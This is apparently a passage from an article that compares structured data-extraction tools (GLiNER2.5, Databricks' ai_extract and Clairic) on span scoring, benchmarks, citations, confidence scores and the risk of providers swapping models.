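Fastino Labs' *Introducing GLiNER2.5* (2026) explains that GLiNER2.5 scores where each value starts and ends, much like the earlier order-number example. Its predecessor, GLiNER2, scored every possible piece of text instead. A 1,500-token invoice has about 18,000 pieces of up to 12 tokens but only 3,000 start and end positions, so the new method is faster on long documents. It also puts no limit on the length of a value.

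Fastino Labs reports a higher average score than GLiNER2's on 16 classification and extraction benchmarks. The most striking gain, 24.75 points, was on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. XNLI is a classification task, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the model extracts data from invoices. The comparison is also between two versions of the same product, and an LLM might score higher than both.

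Benchmark Heaven's results suggest that very small models struggle with tasks that require judgement. One imitation of Jev uses DeBERTa-v3-large, an older Microsoft model of about 0.4 billion parameters that reads text but doesn't write it. The imitation scored 54 for intelligence, against 90 for Jev and 97 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Finding an order number requires much less judgement, so a small model may be adequate for that.

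A model that only points to text on the page can't return a due date that isn't written there, but it could find "3 November 2026" and "30 days" on the invoice, and the company's own code could add them. A company whose invoices arrive as text could handle much of its extraction this way without paying for any model. Photographs are harder because they need OCR first, and D1.2's 51% on mixed inputs shows how poorly that can work.

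### LLM products with scores and citations

Clairic is no longer the only extraction tool with source pointers and confidence scores. Databricks' *ai_extract function* documents a tool that offers both inside the company's database software. A user supplies text and a schema, and the current version returns a value or null for each field, with optional citations and an optional confidence score between 0 and 1.

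Databricks' citations are character offsets for text, as with Clairic, and boxes on the page for PDFs and images. Databricks has the better feature, because Clairic's offsets don't work on photographs.

On plain text, Clairic's offsets look more precise than Databricks's citations because they mark the value alone, at least in the preview. In Databricks's example, "Invoice #12345 from Acme Corp for $1,250.00 dated 2024-01-15", the citations for the invoice number and the supplier's name both cover the first 29 characters, "Invoice #12345 from Acme Corp". A person can easily find the number in that passage, but software can't confirm it simply by comparing the cited text with the value.

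Clairic also keeps p_null separate from the confidence score. With `ai_extract`, a low score on a tracking number could mean that the email has two candidates or none. Clairic lets software distinguish these cases and ask the customer only when the number is probably missing.

`ai_extract` supports text, numbers, true-or-false values, fixed options, and lists or groups of these. Unlike Clairic, it has no types for estimates or forecasts. This doesn't matter to a company that only wants invoice totals, but one that wants a repair cost with an 80% interval would need a tool other than `ai_extract`.

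The open weights may matter more than any of these features. Databricks says it may change the underlying model if another does better on its internal benchmarks. A new model can change what a confidence of 0.9 means, and a company that checks every total with a confidence below 0.9 may not notice. Cloudflare's hosted service has the same problem, as the switch in November showed. But a company that downloads Clairic can keep the version it tested indefinitely, and its threshold will keep the same meaning for the same kind of invoice.
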